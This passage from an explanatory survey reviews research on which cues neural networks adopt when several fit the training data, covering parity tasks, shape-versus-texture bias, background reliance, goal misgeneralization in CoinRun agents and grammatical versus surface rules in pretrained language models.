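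Marty and colleagues then trained ordinary networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, on images that contained all the features. They stopped each run when the loss stopped improving and measured how far accuracy fell when they shuffled one feature across the test images. The observed transition is the training-set size at which the drop for one feature overtakes the drop for the other.

The trained networks went through both crossovers. In the second setting, they relied most on digit shape at intermediate training set sizes and switched to the watermark at larger ones. As the formula predicts, noisier colours made networks switch to digit shape with less data, noisier digit labels made them switch to the watermark with less data, and larger watermark banks meant they needed more data to make that second switch. Across all configurations, the correlation between predicted and observed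 crossover sizes was 0.976.

Some of this agreement would arise even if networks had no preference for short descriptions. A network cannot use a hundred watermarks before it has seen enough images to learn them, so a larger bank would delay the switch in almost any learner. A high correlation also does not show that the predictions are accurate, because it would be just as high if every prediction were ten times too large. The points also lie close to the line where predicted and observed sizes are equal, which is better evidence of accuracy.

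The estimate of the rule's length is also open to question. The theory requires the length of the rule alone, but a prequential code never sends the rule directly, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* points out. According to *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, the total code length includes the rule's length in some sense, but it is unclear how to measure that length separately. There is no agreed value to check the estimate against.

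The theory also predicts an abrupt switch between features, but the networks changed gradually and used both features around the crossover. In the theory, each candidate rule uses one set of features and ignores the rest, so the optimal rule drops the old feature completely at that point. Marty and colleagues suggest that a mixed rule may be optimal near the crossover, in which the network has partly learned the complex feature and still benefits from the simple one. They tested only small fully connected networks, because estimating one learning curve requires training many networks from scratch.

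### Parities hidden in strings of bits

Those networks trained until they stopped improving, so a larger training set usually also meant more training steps. Paren separates training set size from the number of steps with the strings of bits described earlier, where the label is the parity (odd or even) of the number of ones in a hidden half of the string. Longer strings are harder. A network that has found all but one of the hidden bits still predicts at chance, whereas even a rough idea of digit shapes helps.

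With 10,000 training steps, a simple feed-forward network (MLP) reliably learned strings of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000. A Transformer also learned 16-bit strings from 8,000 examples but did worse with more examples. When every batch contained new examples, it failed on 12-bit strings. The table gives the Transformer's accuracy on 18-bit strings, first with 10,000 steps and then with enough steps for about 320 passes over each example.

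| Distinct examples | Passes in 10,000 steps | Training and test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Training and test accuracy, 320 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 1,067 | 99.3%, 53.7% | 81.7%, 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 320 | 88.9%, 75.7% | 86.7%, 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 107 | 59.4%, 54.9% | 79.2%, 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 32 | 50.6%, 50.1% | 100%, 100% |
| 240,000 | Not tested | Not tested | 100%, 100% |

With 10,000 steps, the Transformer memorised the smallest set without learning the rule and could not fit the largest set. With 320 passes over the data, 80,000 examples were enough for perfect accuracy. The two training lengths are identical at 8,000 examples, so the five-point gap in test accuracy there gives a rough idea of how much results vary between runs.

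Paren concludes that varied data slow a Transformer down even when the number of passes is constant. It bases this on 22-bit strings, where training accuracy was 90.4% with 24,000 examples and 77.1% with 240,000, despite ten times as many steps. But test accuracy was higher with the larger set (70.2% compared with 59.7%), so much of the smaller set's training accuracy must come from memorisation, which is easier with fewer examples. The results with a fixed number of steps are better evidence of a slowdown, because test accuracy also fell in those.

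Liu, Goel and colleagues (*Less Data, Faster Training*, 2026) trace a similar effect to how fast the layers of a network grow. They trained MLPs to learn the parity of six of the twenty input bits, using the whole training set in every step. With 16,384 examples, training took 1,500 steps. With all 1,048,576 possible inputs, it took more than 2,000, and each step required 64 times as much computation.

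A small sample contains chance correlations, which make the network's last layer grow quickly. A larger last layer increases the updates to the first layer, which has to find the relevant bits. If this explanation is right, the labels in the small sample should hardly matter. Liu and colleagues found that starting with random labels did give a similar speed-up. They also reduced or removed the gap by giving the layers different initial scales or learning rates. The advantage of small datasets therefore seems to depend largely on the usual training settings, and Liu and colleagues do not expect to see it directly in most collections of ordinary text.

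Their MLPs showed the effect as clearly as their Transformers did, whereas Paren's MLPs improved steadily with more data. The two studies used different optimisers for MLPs, so architecture alone may not explain the contrast in Paren's results.

### Noise and the simpler rule

Paren also made the parity disagree with the label in some examples. MLPs often memorised these exceptions and then did badly on clean test data, while Transformers tended to learn the parity without fitting the exceptions. Averaged over training set sizes, noise harmed MLPs more and longer strings harmed Transformers more.

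The Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLPs at the same width setting. Unlike the MLPs, they were also trained with weight decay, which keeps weights small, and dropout, which switches off random units. Both techniques discourage memorisation and could account for some of the Transformers' tolerance of noise. The Transformers' learning rate was a third of the MLPs', but raising it to match did not remove the effect of dataset size. Paren presents the comparison as a contrast between two whole set-ups, with sizes chosen so that the same range of strings would be challenging for both networks.

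The work builds on *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which compared Transformers with LSTMs. The networks were trained on inputs with randomly flipped bits and tested on clean inputs. When the label was the majority value of three or five hidden bits, the median of 300 Transformers did better than the best of 300 LSTMs. Transformers also learned hidden parities from noisy inputs more often than LSTMs did.

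Parities and majorities of an odd number of bits are special cases, however, because the true rule is also the best way to predict labels from noisy inputs. For most other rules, a different rule predicts the noisy data better. This other rule is usually less sensitive, meaning that flipping one input bit changes its answer less often. Peters and colleagues use low sensitivity as their measure of simplicity. They generated 3,200 random rules that depend on five to eight bits. The Transformers generally failed to learn these rules, although they predicted the noisy data with close to the best possible accuracy.

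The simpler rule was often also more accurate on the training distribution, so this failure does not prove a preference for simple rules. Peters and colleagues therefore built a case where the true rule and a much less sensitive one were almost equally accurate on noisy data. The Transformers converged on the less sensitive rule, while the LSTMs memorised the training examples. When the researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded sensitivity, Transformers could learn the true rule, but only within a narrow range of reward strengths.

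Under the crossover formula, more data of the same kind would never favour the true rule here, because that rule is harder to extract and predicts the training labels no better than its competitor. The claim that more data favours the target feature holds only when the target predicts those labels better.

### Several parities at once

Even when the target is more predictive, the network has to be able to find it. Paren gave networks two parities. One used 8 bits and agreed with the label 85% of the time. The other's length varied from 6 to 12 bits, and its agreement with the label from 50% to 100%. Whenever the more predictive feature was wrong, the other was wrong too, so combining them gave no advantage. With 80,000 examples or more, both architectures learned to use the more predictive feature in every case, as the compression account predicts. But the Transformers were trained for more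 steps on larger datasets. With a fixed 10,000 steps, they learned neither feature from the largest datasets.

A harder dataset had five features, ranging from a 4-bit feature that agreed with the label 60% of the time to a 12-bit feature that always did. Without memorising examples, a network could get another 10% of them right only by learning the next feature. No network came close to 100% accuracy on test data. With 8,000 examples, a small Transformer reached about 78%, far above the best MLP. With much more data, the MLPs did better than the Transformers, which never fitted the training set.

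Paren also combined five weak features, each right 60% of the time, with one that was always right. A majority vote of the five weak features is right about 68% of the time. After 100,000 steps on 8,000 examples, the MLP and the Transformer both fitted about 99.9% of the training data. But when the weak features had 4 or 6 bits, neither network learned to use the perfect feature if it had 10 bits or more. Without the weak features, both had learned 16-bit strings from the same number of examples. Competition from the weak features may explain only part of this failure, because adding them also made the input about six times as long. Training on new examples in every batch improved the MLPs' accuracy throughout, but often reduced the Transformers'.

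Specifying one of the 252 possible halves of a ten-bit string takes 8 bits, and an ideal compressor would save at least that many by using the rule on a few dozen labels. The networks had 8,000 labels and still did not learn it. Marty and colleagues allow for such cases by measuring a rule's complexity from the network's own learning curve, so a parity counts as complex if the network is slow to learn it. This measure then depends on the number of training steps as well as on the rule. When a Transformer is trained for a fixed number of steps, its accuracy can fall as examples are added, and the formula no longer gives a meaningful crossover.

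## Cue conflicts in images and in game-playing agents

Photographs contain cues that nobody designed, such as an elephant's recognisable outline and its wrinkled grey skin, which nearly always appear together. Researchers test which cue a network relies on by making images in which the two conflict.

### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of a second. They tested ResNet-50, a convolutional neural network (CNN), which scans images with small filters. It had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For an image of a cat covered in elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave the label "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%.

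The test covers sixteen categories, such as bear, bottle and clock, with five images for each of the 256 combinations of a shape and a texture. Geirhos and colleagues left out of the analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category. They used only objects and textures that all four of their networks classified correctly when each appeared separately, so that every network could recognise both cues.

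The score, called shape bias, is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{answers that match the shape}}{\text{answers that match the shape or the texture}}$$

| Viewer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The shape bias score ignores answers that match neither cue. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, report that their own ResNet-50 chose the shape for 11.7% of the images and the texture for 48.4%, which gives a shape bias of 19.5%. It chose some other category for the remaining 40%.

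A network's shape bias can therefore rise even if it hardly gets better at recognising shapes. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained a ResNet-50 to tell how far an image had been rotated, then trained a new ImageNet classifier on top of it. Its shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for a similar network trained on ImageNet labels throughout. The rotation-trained network chose the shape for 14.2% of images and the other network for 13.5%. Nearly all of the difference in shape bias came from texture answers, which the rotation-trained network gave for 29.8% of images and the other for 48.2%.

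### Is texture easier to extract?

If extractability explained the preference for texture, networks should learn texture more easily than shape when trained to classify each one separately. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tested this by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with conflicting cues, once with the shapes as labels and once with the textures. They varied the amount of training data from 5% to 100% of each dataset and measured the networks' accuracy. Comparing shape and texture accuracy across these amounts of data is close to comparing the description lengths of the two features.

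The networks learned shape at least as easily as texture. The clearest comparison used large letters made of small copies of another letter, with the large letter as the shape and the small one as the texture. Both cues come from the same alphabet, so neither is harder by definition. Both networks classified the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet learned the large letters with less data and less training time. The comparison is less certain for the style-transfer images, because nobody knows how much of each cue the style transfer preserves.

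This is a problem for any account in which extractability alone determines which cue a network adopts. The more likely explanation is that texture predicts ImageNet's labels very well. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks modified to process images one 9-by-9-pixel patch at a time, which is too small an area for most outlines. The correct class was among such a network's top five predictions for 70% of ImageNet's test photographs, compared with 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

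Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, while the small-patch network's accuracy fell to 10%. The same architecture can therefore learn to rely on either shape or texture, depending on the data.

### Cropping, blur and noise

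The way training images are cropped also affects whether a network relies on shape or texture. Developers usually train image networks on random crops, which may cover as little as 8% of a photograph. A small crop of an elephant shows plenty of skin but perhaps only part of a leg. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith suspected that this makes shape a less reliable cue in training than in full photographs. When they trained on centre crops instead, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and it also rose in the three other networks they tested.

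They also added colour distortion, blur or noise to some training images. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 as they added one change after another.

| Change added to the training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random crops) | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
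| Noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Distortions applied more often | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Training three times as long | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Here shape answers more than tripled, so the higher score reflects greater use of shape. The final network also recognised more hand-drawn sketches of ImageNet's classes (30.5%, compared with 22.4%). Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by more than five percentage points, as one would expect if texture is informative there.

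Other factors mattered less. Replacing convolution with attention, the mechanism that transformers use, lowered the shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%. SimCLR, a method of training without labels, raised it to 37.0%, but ordinary training with labels and the same image distortions raised it to 40.4%.

These experiments show that training data influence which cue a network adopts, but they do not separate predictivity from extractability. Noise makes texture both harder to extract and less predictive of the class, and cropping does the same to shape.

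### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute Geirhos and colleagues' conclusion, arguing that the repainted images do not isolate texture. The "texture" of a chair or a bottle is a picture of many chairs or bottles, so it also contains their contours. The texture also fills the background, so it covers more of the image than the shape does. People in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the sixteen categories, which may have made them more likely to answer by shape.

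Two findings support the objection about the background. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled an object's silhouette with the texture and left the background white, and the networks' preference for texture was less pronounced. Hermann and colleagues also cite Tartaglini and colleagues, who found that networks classified increasingly by shape as the background texture was faded. The icons probably matter less, because people still showed a substantial shape bias when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore the shape and click on the texture.

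Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, instead of putting cues in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut the image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid mainly destroys the overall outline, while a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the parts of an object. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from a list of words. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy on the original images.

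| Viewer | Outline disrupted | Parts disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| DeiT (transformer) | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP (transformer, trained with captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28% when the image was cut into pieces and shuffled, which disrupted the shapes of objects' parts. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mostly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. A network that recognised only texture would probably have kept more of its accuracy after shuffling, because the texture within each piece stays intact.

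The comparison between 28% and 80% is not quite fair because the two interventions differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information, while a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one compared here left about 52% of the texture information. A stronger filter might have reduced the network's accuracy much more, though it would also have damaged shape. Shuffling also adds artificial edges. Modern training recipes include distortions that resemble shuffling, which could explain part of the improvement in the third row.

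The two tests also differ in that a conflict test measures which cue takes priority, while suppression measures whether the network can still recognise objects without one of the cues. Suppose a network can recognise an object by either cue alone but always follows texture when the two disagree. Its shape bias would be 0%, yet removing texture would not reduce its accuracy. A network can therefore depend strongly on local shape and still follow texture in repainted images.

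Burgert and colleagues argue that when cues conflict, a network may follow one only because it is more salient. This is less of an objection to a study of extractability, because salience is part of the subject. But a conflict image can make a cue more salient than it was in training. A shape bias of 22% then describes the network's response to one mixture of shape and texture, and another mixture could give a different score.

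### Networks trained with language

CLIP, which was trained to match images with their captions, came closest to people in all four suppression tests. DeiT, a transformer of the same size trained without captions, was only three percentage points behind CLIP on the hardest test and one or two points behind on the others. Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from language encourages a more human use of cues, but CLIP was also trained on different images, so the captions may not be responsible for the gap.

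Language can also affect which cue a trained model uses. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. These models were often more shape-biased than the image networks inside them, and changing only the prompt moved the shape bias between 49% and 72%. The image and the weights stayed the same, so a difference in how easily the image network encodes each cue cannot explain the shift. For such models, a conflict score therefore depends on the question as well as the model.

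### Shape, texture and colour that always agree

Researchers cannot tell from ImageNet how reliably shape, texture and colour each predict its labels. Hermann and Lampinen therefore generated 100,000 images from ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and selected training sets in which two of the features were perfectly correlated. For example, every triangle and no other shape might be red. The third feature varied independently of the label.

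Before training, they checked how well a linear classifier could read each feature from the upper layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50 with random weights. Colour was easiest, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained the networks on the ambiguous sets and checked again, and the feature that had been easier to read before training was still easier to read afterwards. Colour was far easier to read than shape when both predicted the label, and shape was easier than texture when those two did.

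Training AlexNet sometimes made the feature the network did not adopt harder to decode than it had been at random weights, even though that feature predicted every label. Learning colour had evidently displaced some of the shape information that the untrained network passed on.

This is good evidence for extractability because both features were equally predictive. But three features can be ranked in only six ways, so one matching order could be a coincidence. Hermann and Lampinen also measured what a classifier could read from the network, and did not test the network's answers on images where the features disagreed. A feature that starts out easy to read might remain so whether or not the network uses it.

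They also made the second feature less reliable, so that it agreed less often with the first, which predicted the label perfectly. The networks always strengthened the first feature. They generally suppressed the second or kept it at its original level, and the amount of suppression hardly depended on how often the two features agreed. The second feature became slightly easier to read than before training only when the two agreed at least 90% of the time.

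When neither feature was perfect, ease of extraction could outweigh reliability. Hermann and Lampinen showed this with 32-bit strings instead of images, this time testing which feature the network relied on. It relied more on a simple feature that was right 80% of the time than on a complex one that was right 90% of the time.

That network had only 256 training examples. If each feature errs equally often in both directions, the more reliable one saves about a quarter of a bit per label, or 65 bits in total. Under Marty and colleagues' compression account, the complex rule is worth adopting only if its description is less than 65 bits longer than the simple rule's. A larger training set might therefore have reversed the result, but Hermann and Lampinen did not vary its size in this experiment.

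### Sorting by colour when every cue works

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested how networks classified images with conflicting cues. They modelled their experiment on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which psychologists ask people to sort cards by a rule such as colour or shape and then change the rule. In the training images, colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, and each cue had the same number of values. The test images contained every combination of those values.

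With three classes, a network that sorts only by colour gets every test image right when colour determines the correct answer, and a third of them right when shape, size or orientation does. A simple feed-forward network and a vision transformer behaved almost exactly like this. A small ResNet also relied mainly on colour but made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. The ranking changed little over ten random initialisations. When Scimeca and colleagues left colour out of the set of valid cues, the networks used size instead.

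They repeated the experiment with photographs of faces, where the cues were ethnicity, gender and age. All three types of network relied most on ethnicity and least on age. Someone who trains a network to estimate age on such data could end up with one that mostly sorts people by skin colour. The three cues did not fully account for the networks' accuracy on ordinary test images, so the networks had probably found another cue that nobody had labelled. A conflict test cannot detect such a cue because it only compares the cues its designers thought of.

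Scimeca and colleagues explain the ranking by looking at the space of all possible weight settings. Many settings fit an ambiguous training set, and some of these make the network sort by colour, others by shape. Scimeca and colleagues report that the settings for preferred cues take up far more of the space. If 99% of the settings that fit the data sorted by colour, a training procedure that picked one of them at random would almost always produce a colour network. The loss also tends to be flatter around the settings for preferred cues, so small changes to the weights increase it less.

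Scimeca and colleagues trace this abundance to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Earlier theoretical work found that far more weight settings produce simple functions than complex ones. No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, but the estimates they used correlated well with which cues the networks adopted.

Gradient descent, however, starts from a particular point instead of picking weights at random, and it learns some patterns faster than others, as the kernel accounts describe. In these experiments, the cues that networks learn faster also occupy a larger volume of weight space, so the results do not show which of these properties determines the cue a network adopts. A useful test would need a cue that networks learn quickly but that few weight settings implement.

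The preference for colour also does not hold in every dataset. Geirhos and colleagues cite research in which ImageNet networks classified by shape more than by colour, although another study contradicts this. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, ResNet-50 kept 92% of its accuracy without colour. Cars and bottles come in many colours, so colour predicts an object's class much less reliably in ordinary photographs than in the artificial images. Ease of extraction seems to predict the adopted cue best when the experimenter has first made the cues equally reliable.

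### Larger objects and smaller backgrounds

The studies by Hermann and Lampinen and by Scimeca and colleagues compare different kinds of cue. Hermann and colleagues instead varied the availability (ease of use) of a single cue. Each of their images contained a circle and a square, whose colours carried the two features. The square was the target and always covered 400 pixels, while the circle was up to five times as large.

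When both features predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, a small ResNet relied more on the circle if the circle was larger. With a circle four times the size of the square, the network favoured the circle even when it was less reliable. Size did not affect how well the colours predicted the label, so this result directly shows that a cue's area in the image influences which cue the network uses. This effect may also explain why networks often rely on the background rather than the object in front of it.

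Hermann and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of images that combine photographs of land and water birds with land and water backgrounds. The bird matched the label in 99% of images, and the researchers varied how often the background did. As the background became more reliable, the network's accuracy rose on images where bird and background agreed and fell sharply where they disagreed. A statistically optimal classifier's accuracy would have changed far less. The same happened with CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, when the network had to predict whether annotators had labelled a face "attractive" and smiling was the competing feature.

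They then altered the Waterbirds training images to make the background harder to use.

| Change to the training images | Effect on images where bird and background disagree |
|---|---|
| Enlarging the bird, which shrinks the visible background | More answers follow the bird |
| Removing up to eight of the nine sections of the background | More answers follow the bird |
| Converting the background to greyscale | More answers follow the bird |
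| Blurring out the fine detail of the background | More answers follow the bird |
| Adding noise to the background | More answers follow the bird |

They trained at least 500 networks for each type of change. The same pattern appeared when they kept an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 fixed and trained only a new output layer, although pretraining made the network less dependent on the background overall. Maps of the image regions that influenced the answers also showed that networks trained on small birds responded mainly to the background, while those trained on large birds responded mainly to the bird.

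These results are harder to interpret than those for circles and squares, because altering the background changes how well its visible part predicts the label as well as how easily the network can use it. Greying a lake removes the blue that helped to identify it as water, and a background with eight of its nine sections missing may no longer show whether it is land or water. Enlarging the bird also makes its details easier to see. The experiments show that weakening the background shifts the choice towards the bird, but only the artificial images hold reliability constant.

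Lim and colleagues provide some evidence that learning speed is involved. They mapped which parts of an image contribute to the patterns that a small convolutional network learns fastest. In Waterbirds, these patterns depended on the background. In CelebA, where the task was to recognise blonde hair, they depended more on the edges of the face and the background than on the hair.

### Agents that ignore the coin

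A game-playing agent learns from rewards instead of labels, but its training can be just as ambiguous. CoinRun is a platform game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward for reaching a coin at the far right. "Get the coin" and "run to the end of the level" therefore lead to the same behaviour.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin. The agents still dodged obstacles skilfully, but often ran past the coin to the end of the level, which was the competing goal. The test probably understates how often they pursued that goal, because an agent heading for the end will sometimes pick up a coin that is in its way.

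Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels corrected much of the problem. Agents clearly improved at about 2%, and they followed the coin more often as the share grew. This is the same remedy as adding counter-examples to a fine-tuning set, and the rate is in the range that worked for the easier targets when GPT-2 learned from a reward. The cases can't be compared more closely because nobody measured the description lengths of the two goals in CoinRun. Running right requires hardly any information about the coin's location, which suggests that it is the easier rule, but this is an inference from the game's design.

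The same researchers set up two similar conflicts in mazes. In one, agents learned to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, they tended to go to the corner anyway. Allowing the cheese to appear in a larger area during training made them more likely to go to it. In the other maze, agents trained to reach a yellow line were tested with a red line and a yellow gem. They generally went to the gem, which looks like the preference for colour over shape that image networks showed.

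Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined that last result in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and tested them in over ten million episodes. They concluded that the agents detected the goal through a particular colour channel. A screen image consists of red, green and blue channels, and yellow is bright in both red and green. An agent that detects brightness in the green channel will find a yellow gem and miss a red line, even if it has no general representation of colour or shape.

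Which channel an agent used was arbitrary. Agents trained identically except for their random seeds could also have different preferences, and a few behaved very unlike the rest. When two channels reveal the goal equally well, neither is easier to extract, so extractability does not predict which one an agent will use. In such cases, researchers can infer little about the next agent from a single trained one, and they need many training runs to tell a stable preference from the effect of a seed.

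## Surface and grammatical rules after pretraining

Cue conflicts are easier to find in sentences than in images, where researchers have to construct most of them. Every sentence has a grammatical structure as well as surface properties, such as length and word order, and a limited set of sentences usually fits rules of both kinds. The first two sentences below fit both "the main verb ends in -ing" and "'the' comes before 'a'". The last two each fit only one of these rules.

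| Sentence | Main verb ends in "-ing" | "The" comes before "a" | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The cat who eats a mouse is purring" | Yes | Yes | Training, label 1 |
| "A cat who is eating the mouse purrs" | No | No | Training, label 0 |
| "A cat who eats the mouse is purring" | Yes | No | Test, label 1 |
| "The cat who is eating a mouse purrs" | No | Yes | Test, label 0 |

A network can apply the rule about "the" and "a" by scanning the words from left to right. The rule about the main verb is harder to apply. Every sentence in the table has exactly one verb ending in "-ing", so the network must work out whether that verb belongs to the main clause or to the clause that begins with "who".

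### Forming questions

Linguists have argued about a conflict of this kind for decades. English turns "The man has gone" into a question by moving the auxiliary verb "has" to the front. "The man who has gone has seen the cat" has two auxiliaries. Moving the one in the main clause gives the correct "Has the man who has gone seen the cat?", while moving the first one gives the ungrammatical "Has the man who gone has seen the cat?" Most questions contain only one auxiliary, so they fit both rules, yet all native speakers end up with the main-clause rule. Noam Chomsky concluded that people have an innate preference for rules based on structure.

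McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018, 2020) trained networks from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training sentences came from a small artificial grammar and fit both a rule based on word order and a rule based on grammatical structure. *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?* (Warstadt and Bowman, 2020) reports that five of the six architectures in the 2018 study preferred the word-order rule. The exceptions in this line of work were networks that received each sentence already parsed into a tree.

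Those networks had never seen natural text, so Warstadt and Bowman tested the larger version of BERT, which had been pretrained on it. They fine-tuned it to separate correct questions from incorrect ones, using training questions that also fit the rule "move the last auxiliary". They then tested it on questions where that rule fails. Three more tasks had the same design. They trained twenty classifiers per task and counted a pair of test sentences as correct only if the classifier labelled both correctly, so guessing would score 25%.

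| Task | Share of test pairs correct |
|---|---|
| Which auxiliary has moved to the front | Above 99% in all twenty runs |
| Whether "himself" or "themselves" matches the right noun | Median above 92%, but about half in some runs |
| Whether the verb in the embedded clause is in the past tense | Median above 99%, with two runs between 75% and 90% |
| Whether a negation governs "any" | Median of about 0%, maximum of 32% |

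BERT might have passed the first two tasks because it had already learned during pretraining which sentences are acceptable. The tense task controls for this because both classes contain acceptable sentences, and nothing in pretraining specifically favors sorting them by the tense of an embedded verb.

The failure with "any" is hard to interpret. Six of the twenty classifiers sorted the test sentences consistently, but by neither of the two rules Warstadt and Bowman had in mind. They grouped together the sentences with "any" near the end, where it is also in the main clause, so they may have followed another structural rule. Similarly, an unnoticed surface rule could explain a success. Warstadt and Bowman estimate the probability of such a coincidence in at least three of the four tasks at about 5%, but they assume that a surface rule is equally likely to produce each of the four possible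 ways of answering a test pair. They also did not run the tasks on a BERT without pretraining, so the contrast with McCoy, Frank and Linzen's networks compares two different experiments.

### The Mixed Signals Generalization Set

Warstadt and colleagues studied how the preference for grammatical rules develops as the amount of pretraining text grows. Their test, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS), uses four grammatical features and five surface features.

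| Kind | Feature | A sentence has it if |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | Morphology | It contains an irregular past-tense verb, such as "slept" |
| Grammatical | Syntactic category | It contains an adjective |
| Grammatical | Syntactic construction | It is built like "Sue is eager to sleep", not like "Sue is likely to sleep" |
| Grammatical | Syntactic position | Its main verb ends in "-ing" |
| Surface | Absolute position | Its first word is "the" |
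| Surface | Length | It has more than a set number of words |
| Surface | Lexical content | It contains "the" |
| Surface | Relative position | "The" comes before "a" |
| Surface | Orthography | It is in title case, with capitals as in a headline |

"Sue is eager to sleep" and "Sue is likely to sleep" look alike, but "eager" describes Sue, while "likely" describes the prospect of her sleeping. Linguists call the first construction control and the second raising.

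Pairing each grammatical feature with each surface feature gives twenty ambiguous tasks. In each task, the grammatical feature is the target and the surface feature is its competitor. The model trains on 10,000 sentences generated from templates, and the test sentences come from different templates. Where a feature depends on particular words, the test also uses different words, so a model cannot recognise irregular verbs by memorising the ones in the training set.

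There are also nine unambiguous control tasks, one per feature. Warstadt and colleagues excluded a model from the comparison of two features if it scored below 0.7 on the control for either one.

They score both kinds of task with the Matthews correlation, which measures how closely a model's answers follow the labels. On the ambiguous tasks they call it the linguistic bias score. The test contains only sentences on which the two features disagree, with labels that follow the grammatical one, and the score is

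$$\text{LBS} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

where *TP* and *TN* are the numbers of sentences that the model correctly labels 1 and 0, and *FP* and *FN* are the numbers that it wrongly labels 1 and 0. Suppose a test has fifty sentences with each label, and the model answers 1 on 45 of the first fifty and 15 of the second. Then *TP* is 45, *FN* is 5, *FP* is 15 and *TN* is 35, and the score is 1,500 divided by about 2,449, or 0.61. A model that always follows grammar scores 1 and one that always follows the surface feature scores −1.

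Warstadt and colleagues tested thirteen versions of RoBERTa. They pretrained twelve of them, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words from Wikipedia and self-published books. The thirteenth was the public RoBERTa-base, pretrained on about 30 billion words. They also repeated every ambiguous task with 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences replaced by disambiguating ones, both target-only and competing-only. With three learning rates for each combination, the study took 3,471 fine-tuning runs.

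### Representing a feature long before preferring it

Most models did almost perfectly on the controls. Even those pretrained on 1 million words could learn to detect irregular verbs and the form of the main verb. The exceptions were adjectives and the control construction, which models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words learned poorly.

The ambiguous tasks gave a very different result.

| Pretraining text | Without disambiguating examples | Share of disambiguating examples at which grammar overtakes the surface rule |
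|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | Surface rule | Not completed at 1% |
| 10 million words | Surface rule | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million words | Surface rule | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Surface rule | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words | Often grammar, often the surface rule | Already under way at 0% |

A model pretrained on 100 million words could detect all four grammatical features, but it usually relied on a surface feature when one fit the labels equally well. Only RoBERTa-base, pretrained on three hundred times as much text, regularly relied on the grammatical features instead. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that pretraining contributes to this preference for grammar mainly by helping models learn which features matter, rather than how to extract them.

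The evidence for a preference without any disambiguating examples comes from only one model, though, RoBERTa-base. It came from another group, and its pretraining text also included news and web pages, so it differs from the billion-word models in more than the amount of text. The evidence from the disambiguating examples is stronger because it covers all the models: those pretrained on more text generally needed fewer examples. The comparison is less clear at the lower end of the range because the smallest models had 45 million parameters and the others had 125 million.

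### Which pairs resisted

The models preferred some surface features much more strongly than others. They had little preference for length, and most chose the grammatical rule over it even without disambiguating examples. Their strongest preference was for title case, followed by the presence and order of "the" and "a". In the slides of a later talk, *Language Models and Human Language Acquisition*, Warstadt also describes the bias towards the first word of the sentence as very strong.

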